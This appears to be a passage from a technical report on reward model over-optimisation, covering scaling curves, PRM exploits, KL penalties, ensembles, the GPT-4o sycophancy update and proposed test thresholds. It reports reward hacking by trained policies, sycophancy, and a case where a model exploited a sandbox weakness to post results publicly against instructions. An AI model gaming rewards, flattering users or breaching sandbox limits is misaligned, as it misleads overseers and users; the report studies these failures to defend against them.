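Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect in the experiments described earlier, where a large reward model served as the gold standard. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of various sizes, using best-of-N or PPO. Most runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

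They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve for each method. Two constants, α and β, describe how fast the gold reward rises and how soon the improvement fades. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β. Solving for d gives:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
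|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, it peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20.1.

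Errors in the constants shift the estimated peak much more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. An error of 10 per cent in the ratio α/β would put the peak between 5.1 and 7.6 in the best-of-N example, but between 12 and 33 in the reinforcement learning example. A curve that fits past results well can therefore still be a poor guide to when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000, which corresponds to a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning curve must be wrong very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

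Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, whereas training for four epochs instead of one did not change it.

A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

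Quality still peaks and then falls when a policy is trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for length changed the results at each divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

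### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model of the problem. In their model, every possible output has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with a KL budget of K, informed by M comparisons, can improve the expected gold reward by at most:

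σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy chosen independently of the rewards gains nothing on average. A standard inequality limits how much a policy at divergence K can differ from such a policy, so its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data term follows from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other output, so the policy can at most find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where no compared output is suitable.

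If p = 1, the data term limits the gain to 3.77σ with 600 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent. Another 37 per cent increase would take about 35 billion comparisons. The percentage depends on p, which nobody knows for a real dataset. With p = 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by 84 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. The bound levels off at high divergence but does not fall. In their proof, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising it can never lower the expected gold reward. The formula therefore explains diminishing returns but not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, which must come from proxies that extrapolate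 badly.

#### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 outputs each, they used each proxy for best-of-N selection and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They also tried tilting, which reweights the sampled outputs as an ideal KL-regularised policy would.

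They then fitted four curves to the results of ten models in each setting. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings. The noisy labels were random choices made with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and about a third differed from the exact labels.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
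| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest proxy, but paired tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Each curve had a free starting level and slope, so the fits support the predicted shape but do not test the size of the bound.

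Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results also do not show whether the improvement came from more comparisons or from more varied prompts. Their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. They took the gold rewards from a model rather than people, and they did not train a policy. The experiment therefore supports a rule about selecting from existing outputs, but extending the rule to reinforcement learning is still conjecture.

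### Process reward models under optimisation

Scores for single steps might seem harder to exploit, since every step has to look right. Policies have nevertheless found ways to raise them without reasoning better. Besides the padding with trivial steps mentioned earlier, Rahman and colleagues observed two other failures when they trained with a generative process reward model (PRM):

- Without strict rules on the format of an answer, the policy learned to make the PRM judge material other than the assigned problem. It earned perfect scores while its test accuracy fell almost to zero.
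- When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

Padding a solution and merging its steps are opposite strategies, but both result from how the researchers combined the step scores. With fixed rules on format, a reward based on the PRM's final verdict avoided these failures. The earlier comparison showed that it could also train a better policy than an answer checker. Accuracy on three benchmarks was 29.7 per cent when a coin flip decided the rewards and 41.1 per cent with the PRM, so the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone.

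#### Rising rewards without correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report much worse results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, using only PRM scores as the reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had stopped making mathematical claims and the PRM therefore found no errors.

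One experiment tested how much of the Skywork reward came from style by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition while keeping the mathematical content. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. The rest of the gain is not necessarily an improvement in reasoning, because the PRM may also reward wrong content.

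This was a severe test because a small policy rarely solves AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues report no run that used an answer checker as the reward, which would have shown how much the policy could improve on these problems with a reliable reward. The results still show that a policy can get a near-perfect PRM score while solving almost none of the problems.

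They also tested the PRMs without training a policy. Harmless changes of wording altered the scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. A reliable checker should reject nearly all solutions that are paired with an unrelated problem, but this pairing lowered the average score by only 0.32 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM.

In another test, they used full access to each PRM's weights to search for text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the small Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose from 0.320 to at most 0.389, and the Qwen PRM's hardly rose. Yet the Qwen PRM gave the worst result in reinforcement learning. A PRM that resists a direct search for high-scoring text may therefore still be unsafe to train with.

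#### Stress tests

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, ran an automated search for exploits, using edits from 25 categories to alter correct solutions. An edit counted as an exploit if it made the final answer wrong but still raised the process reward model's overall score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| PRM and problems | Step scores combined by | Exploits found | Largest rise in score |
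|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | Mean | 44 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | Minimum | 1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | Mean | 41 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | Minimum | 19 | 0.020 |
| RLHFlow PRM, GSM8K | Either | Hundreds | 0.005 |

Counting exploits can mislead unless the report also gives how much they raise the score. The RLHFlow PRM, built on Llama 3.1, had far more exploits than the Qwen PRM, but their effect was negligible. For the Qwen PRM, when its scores were averaged, the search found an exploit on 16.8 per cent of 107 GSM8K problems (95 per cent interval 10.3 to 24.3), but only 3.7 per cent of the problems had one that raised the score by more than 0.1.

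Using the lowest step score as the reward for a whole solution prevents a policy from raising its reward by adding high-scoring steps, a common exploit when scores are averaged. It does not protect against edits to the lowest-scoring step itself. Developers should therefore stress-test a process reward model (PRM) together with the rule they will use to combine its scores.

Shihab and Afrin also prove that the share of categories tested and repaired puts no useful limit on how severe the worst remaining exploit can be, because the search may have missed its category. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96 per cent of them still left an exploit 62 per cent as severe as the original worst one. A stronger guarantee would need a measure of how far any possible edit is from one already tested, and a limit on how quickly scores can change over that distance, but neither is available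 for ordinary text.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied its strength for a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. For the gold reward, the penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

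Stopping early is useful if developers know when to stop, which requires measuring the gold reward. A penalty chosen without these measurements could restrict the policy too much or let optimisation continue past the point where the gold reward peaks.

Kwa and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. A KL penalty can fail if the scoring error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's outputs has ordinary quality but a mistaken score of 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1 per cent of the time, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the starting policy. Its average score is 10 points higher, but its average quality is the same. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality behind Aouad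 and colleagues' bound would limit the error's contribution to the average score to 0.41 at that divergence.

When the error is heavy-tailed, the average score can rise without limit even if the divergence is arbitrarily small, so a low divergence is not evidence that a high score is genuine. Limiting the range of the scores removes this danger but does not prevent exploitation. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the PRM scores could not exceed 1, and the policy still learned to earn high rewards for wrong solutions.

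### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models reduces errors they do not share. In the first example, where quality and error each had a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs had an expected quality of 1.25. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises that expected quality to 1.58. With a perfect reward model, it would be 1.77.

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models raises the expected quality to only 1.39. Adding more models cannot raise it above 1.44, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Four models with independent errors would therefore do better than any number of models with this correlation.

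Stress tests suggest that reward models share many weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin took the exploits they had found for the Qwen process reward model (PRM) when its step scores were averaged, and tried them on the RLHFlow PRM. All of them raised its score too, if only slightly. Of the exploits found for the RLHFlow PRM, 93 per cent worked on the Qwen PRM. Two PRMs from different developers would therefore often agree on the same wrong solution, and comparing their scores would not reveal the error.

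Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses but did not test this.

### Fresh labels and repairs

New labels on the current policy's outputs address the mismatch between training data and use. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. Adding up the gains from all rounds gives a final gold reward of:

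d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single round is βd log k. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and a distance of 4.48, two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 3.03.

This is a derivation, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula also predicts unlimited improvement as the rounds become shorter, so it must fail when they are short enough. Even where it holds, fresh labels do not change the part of the curve that depends on α, which Gao and colleagues associate with selection error.

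The experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier give more direct evidence, because training a reward model on the policy's own outputs made it better at ranking them. The main obstacle is the cost of new labels in every round.

Developers can also train on exploits that a stress test has uncovered. Shihab and Afrin did this for the Qwen PRM with exploits from 53 problems, then ran a new search on 54 others. The repair had these effects, with ranges where the results varied between runs:

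| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 14.8% | 3.7–7.4% |
| Largest rise in score | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.342 | Up to 0.385 |

The repair made exploits rarer, but the worst one kept more than half its original strength, and the scores became less accurate as probabilities. Training on exploits from a random search repaired the PRM at least as well as training on those from the more elaborate search. All the exploits used in training came from one family of edits, so the test does not show whether the repair protects against other kinds. Shihab and Afrin did not train a policy with the repaired PRM.

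New labels also repeat any bias in the people or signals that supply them. Gao and colleagues give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to do what they asked.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A biased signal of this kind contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

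*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause. The company trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

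Changing the weights on the reward signals can make training favour flattery, even when the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9 (invented numbers). If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and approval has 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.55. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62.

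Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation used in release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test and the new reward signal both measured whether people liked the answers, including through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to please users would likely do well on the test. A useful check would have measured something flattery could not improve, such as whether the model corrected a user's mistake.

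The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

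OpenAI's account does not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no reward curves, KL divergences or results from training without the new signal. It is unclear whether the policy had passed a peak like the one Gao and colleagues measured, or whether the new combination of rewards favoured sycophancy from the start. If the rewards favoured it from the start, a tighter KL budget would have made the shift towards sycophancy smaller, but training would still have pushed the policy in that direction.

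## Setting thresholds for claims about learned rewards

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Such a test needs a pass mark, as does any test of a reward model.

### Existing thresholds

A search of OpenAI's documents and recent research papers found no standard, benchmark or developer's document that sets a numerical threshold for trusting a learned reward. The search did not cover EU guidance or standards from bodies such as ISO and NIST, which may include one.

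OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, is the most relevant document from a developer. A safety case is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend repairing flawed training data and tuning graders, the programs or models that score each attempt, to penalise exploiting a test. They also call for "blocking thresholds", but these concern models that recognise when they are being tested, and the article gives no figure for them.

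The guidelines also rely on people's judgement. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary by 卜, describes a dissent report, in which a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November follow-up, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed training to employee use, and another before public release.

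Of the research papers, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes nearest to setting a pass mark in advance. It describes a four-stage protocol for a safety reward, which is the probability that a judge model assigns to the answer to a yes/no question. Researchers freeze the questions before training and use human-labelled responses to find which way the judge tends to err. They then train a policy with the reward and calculate a 95 per cent interval for the change in a rate called PHR, which training should lower. The reward passes if the whole interval lies below zero. If the whole interval lies above zero, they look for another judge or another form of reward. The reference judge used to measure PHR may share the blind spots of the judge that supplied the reward, so a significant rise under a second reference judge leads to an audit. The rule sets no minimum size for the improvement, so a tiny one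 would pass if the researchers measured it precisely enough.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether a reward model remains suitable when its inputs are perturbed. It combines a p-value with an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the average difference between paired results divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The p-value alone is a poor threshold because it depends on the number of pairs tested. With a d of 0.05, the t statistic is 1.6 for 1,000 pairs and 5 for 10,000, so the same small effect goes from insignificant to highly significant.

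### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An accuracy of 70 per cent is well above chance on a test with four outputs per prompt, but less so with two. The right threshold also depends on how often people agree with each other. A cut-off of 70 per cent would have rejected Stiennon and colleagues' reward model on pairs from the policy trained with reinforcement learning, although the model did about as well as a second labeller. The same cut-off would be far too low for arithmetic problems with known answers.

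Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose two reward models are both right on 75 per cent of pairs. One makes mistakes only where the two outputs are almost equally good, so they do little harm. The other is wrong on the quarter of pairs where the worse output flatters the user, so a policy trained against it would learn to flatter.

### Low error and high regret

Even a very high accuracy can't guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low expected error on its training distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the gap between the gold reward of the best achievable policy and that of the trained policy. A small invented case shows how this happens. A policy writes three kinds of output, and the reward model's training data contain them in the same proportions:

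| Kind of output | Share | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 19.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | 80.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the bad outputs. Its expected error is 0.001 × 1.1, or 0.0011, and it correctly ranks 99.4 per cent of random pairs that contain two different kinds of output. But the policy that maximises the proxy produces only bad outputs, so its gold reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

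Two conditions produce this result. The misjudged outputs are so rare in the training data that they barely affect the average error, and optimisation can make them common. If every output were common enough in the data, a low expected error would be a guarantee. The policy that maximises the proxy can pass over the best output only if the proxy scores the best output too low, the chosen output too high, or both. These two errors must add up to at least the regret. If each output makes up at least a share q of the data, the two errors contribute at least q × regret to the expected error ε, so:

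regret ≤ ε / q

In the example, the limit is 0.0011/0.001 = 1.1, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would require an expected error of 0.0001. The guarantee is useless for real text, because a particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ even if each token has a probability of 0.5.

Aouad and colleagues cite two related results. Skalse and colleagues (2022) found that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is immune to reward hacking only if it ranks policies in the same order as the gold reward. Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. A pessimistic estimate would help in the example if the reward model's uncertainty about the rare outputs were large enough to bring their scores below 1.0.

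#### What regularisation changes

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for the three kinds of output depends on the penalty's strength:

| Penalty strength λ | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 3.19 | 1.043 | 0.573 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 6.81 | 1.099 | 0.009 | 0.99 |

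A well-chosen penalty removes nearly all the regret, but a weak one makes the policy worse than it was before training. The right strength depends on how large the reward model's errors are on outputs that hardly ever appear in the test. If the model scored the bad outputs 2.0 instead of 1.1, its pairwise accuracy would be unchanged and its expected error would still be 0.002, but λ = 0.1 would now lead to a regret of 0.99.

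A KL budget works in a similar way. If a policy writes only outputs from a group that had probability q under the starting model, and keeps their original proportions, its divergence is log(1/q). This is 6.9 nats for one output in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. A budget of 14 nats, the divergence that Stiennon and colleagues' final policy reached, therefore allows a policy to write only a kind of text that its starting model produced once in a million outputs. A random test of a few thousand of the starting model's outputs would probably contain no text of that kind.

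### Requirements for the four claims

The requirements in this table are this report's own proposal. "Lower bound" means the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. The 5-point margins are examples, and developers should choose theirs before collecting any labels.

| Claim | Population | Measure | Comparison | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicts held-out labels | New prompts and annotators | Share of labels predicted correctly | A stated accuracy | Lower bound above the stated accuracy |
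| B: ranks a policy's outputs | Pairs of on-policy outputs from one version of the policy | Agreement with a person's label | A second person's agreement with that label | Lower bound for the difference above −5 points |
| C: improves a policy up to a KL budget | New prompts, with policy versions at several KL values | How often people prefer the trained policy to the starting one | An even split | Lower bound above 50% at every tested value up to the budget |
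| D: replaces human judgement | Several finished policies | Win rate predicted from the scores | Win rate in a blind human comparison | 90% interval for the error within ±5 points |

#### Claim A

Suppose a developer wants to show that a reward model's accuracy is above 70 per cent, and it is really 75 per cent. The test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model whose accuracy is 70 per cent or less, and an 80 per cent chance of passing this one. The corresponding points of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of independent pairs is:

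n = [(1.645 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 500

The reward model passes if it predicts at least 367 of the 500 labels, or 73.4 per cent. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the gap between the model's true accuracy and the threshold. About 120 pairs would be enough if the true accuracy were 80 per cent, but 3,200 would be needed if it were 72 per cent. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the 500 pairs should come from 500 different prompts.

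The test no longer supports the claim if the training data included test prompts or close copies of them, if the developer used the same test to choose among several reward models, or if the labels that matter come from a different group of people.

#### Claim B

Two people must independently label each pair of outputs, both generated by the policy with the same system prompt and sampling settings that training will use. The developer then compares how often the reward model agrees with the first person and how often the second person agrees with the first. This comparison allows for pairs that are hard to tell apart, which a fixed accuracy threshold would not.

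If the reward model is really as good as the second person, and only one of the two agrees with the first person on 40 per cent of pairs, the test needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 990 pairs

The reward model should also pass separately on any subject or type of request where a failure would be serious. With 990 pairs in total, a category that makes up a tenth of them has only 99, too few for a reliable result.

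The claim lapses when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of finished models. Researchers told a new model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, and OpenAI's existing deployment tests had not caught such behaviour. OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when they reflect the tasks and running times of real use. Although OpenAI was not testing a reward model, the case shows how a test that suited earlier models can miss the behaviour of a more persistent one.

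#### Claim C

The developer trains a policy, saves versions at several KL values (such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats), and has people compare each with the starting policy. In the example with three kinds of output, a single measurement at 1.46 nats would have shown an excellent policy but missed the decline that followed by 3.19 nats. Aouad and colleagues' rule that the budget should grow with log(pM) can help the developer choose where to measure, but it cannot replace the measurements because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 8.0 if p is 0.01 and 3.4 if p is 0.0001.

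Researchers have to fix the stopping rule before anyone sees the results. A simple rule is to test the versions in order of increasing divergence from the starting policy, stop at the first that fails, and claim only the divergence budget of the last version that passed. The risk of approving any version that does not beat the starting policy then stays at 5 per cent, without a correction for multiple tests.

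If people really prefer a version to the starting policy 60 per cent of the time, 153 comparisons give it an 80 per cent chance of passing. Four such versions have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of all passing. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 260 comparisons per version, or 1,040 in total.

A policy can pass the test after its quality has peaked, because it may still be better than the starting model. To find the peak, the developer has to compare neighbouring versions, which is much harder. If the true win rate between two versions is 53 per cent, the developer needs about 1,700 comparisons to show that people prefer one to the other.

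The claim no longer applies if the developer changes the training algorithm, the prompts or the weights given to different reward signals. It never covers divergences larger than the largest one tested.

#### Claim D

Here the scores have to predict how people would judge finished policies. The developer calculates how often one policy's output scores higher than another's, then has people compare the same outputs, shown in random order, without knowing which policy produced them or how they scored. If the predicted win rate is exactly right and near 50 per cent, about 860 comparisons give an 80 per cent chance that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the prediction error falls within 5 percentage points of zero.

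That result covers one pair of policies, but the claim is about policies that people have not yet judged. If the scores pass this test for ten out of ten independently trained pairs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is still 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 pairs without a failure.

If a claim is to cover policies trained against the reward model, the tests must include some of those policies. The claim no longer applies if the reward model changes in any way or if policies are optimised beyond the tested range.

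### From costs to a cut-off

The 70 per cent in the example for claim A was arbitrary. A better threshold takes account of what each mistake would cost. False acceptance means using a reward model that turns out to be bad, and false rejection means discarding a good one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when:

probability that it is good > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

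If a failed training run costs $900,000 and replacing a good reward model costs $100,000, the developer should accept a reward model only if the probability that it is good is above 0.9.

To turn this into a test score, suppose that good reward models have an accuracy of 75 per cent, bad ones have 65 per cent, and half of all candidates are good. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.75/0.65, and each error multiplies them by 0.25/0.35. The table gives the number of correct predictions needed for acceptance:

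| False acceptance costs | 50 pairs | 200 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as false rejection | 36 (72%) | 141 (70.5%) | 702 (70.2%) |
| 9 times as much | 40 (80%) | 145 (72.5%) | 707 (70.7%) |
| 99 times as much | 45 (90%) | 150 (75%) | 712 (71.2%) |

The cut-off depends on the size of the test and on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. When a bad decision would have serious consequences, a small test needs an extreme result, but in a large test an accuracy only slightly above the midpoint can be enough.

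The calculation's weak point is its assumption that developers know what accuracy makes a reward model good. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a low benchmark score can identify a broken reward model, but that benchmark scores can't identify which of the sound models will train the best policy. An accuracy cut-off is therefore best used to screen out bad candidates before training trials. In those trials, developers can apply the same formula to the gold reward.

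### Abstention

A developer can also use a reward model only for the cases where it is reliable, and send the rest to people. Suppose a review costs $5, a wrong answer that reaches a user costs $20, and an answer has probability p of being correct. Skipping the review is cheaper when 20 × (1 − p) is less than 5, which means p is above 0.75. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the answers it is applied to.

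*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) compares two outputs using a confidence interval for the difference between their rewards. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6, the first output is better at the chosen confidence level. If it runs from −0.3 to 1.1, it includes zero and the comparison is inconclusive. The paper also uses uncertainty in what it calls a pessimistic version of best-of-N. In its usual form, pessimistic selection picks the output with the highest lower bound. It would pick an output that scores 1.6 ± 0.3 over one that scores 2.0 ± 1.2, because their lower bounds are 1.3 and 0.8.

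*RewardUQ* separates confident from unconfident predictions, so a developer can see how abstaining on the unconfident ones would affect accuracy and the share of pairs decided. Suppose 60 per cent of predictions are confident and correct, 5 per cent confident and wrong, 20 per cent unconfident and correct, and 15 per cent unconfident and wrong (invented figures). Overall accuracy is 80 per cent. If the reward model abstains when it is unconfident, it decides 65 per cent of pairs and is right on 92 per cent of those. However, the user chooses the width of the intervals, so the method does not guarantee any particular error rate.

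#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control provides such a guarantee. Suppose a system releases an answer without review if its score is above a threshold, and the developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance that the next answer is both released and wrong. The developer collects n answers with checked labels and chooses the lowest threshold t that satisfies:

(number of answers released and wrong at t + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

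With 999 answers, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong ones. With 19, it can't let any wrong ones through, and with 18 no threshold qualifies, so people have to review everything.

The extra 1 treats the next answer as a wrong release. The guarantee then follows from exchangeability, the assumption that all the answers, old and new, were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the next answer is no more likely to be one of the wrong releases than any earlier answer. The method also needs a loss that cannot rise as the threshold rises, which holds here because a higher threshold never releases an answer that a lower one held back.

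The guarantee is an average over all answers, including those the system withholds. If the system releases only 20 per cent of answers, up to a quarter of those could be wrong without exceeding the 5 per cent limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give an error rate above the limit.

Policy training breaks exchangeability because it changes the policy to raise the scores. If the trained policy scores above the old threshold on 90 per cent of prompts but is correct on only 60 per cent, the system releases a wrong answer on at least 30 per cent of prompts, six times the limit. Selecting the best of several outputs also breaks exchangeability, unless the developer calibrated on outputs selected in the same way.

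The straightforward remedy is to freeze the policy, collect new labels on its outputs and choose the threshold again. Reweighting the old outputs by how much more likely the new policy is to write them than the old one would save labels, but it works only when the policy has changed little. The number of old outputs needed typically grows like e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old one in nats. At 14 nats, that is more than a million outputs.

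#### Abstention during training

If the reward model abstains while a policy is training, the algorithm still needs a rule for handling the output. Giving it a reward of zero can encourage the policy to write answers on which the reward model abstains. For example, if correct answers earn +1, wrong ones earn −1 and the policy is right 30 per cent of the time, its average reward is −0.4, so it can do better by causing abstentions. Dropping these outputs from the update avoids that incentive. *RewardUQ* cites earlier work that filters out uncertain rewards or penalises them.

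*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead weights each output according to how far the reward model could be perturbed before the output's advantage might change sign. A change of sign would make training discourage an output it would otherwise encourage, or the reverse. The paper reports that this method, SignCert-PO, prevented reward hacking and improved the true reward.

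### The cost of testing

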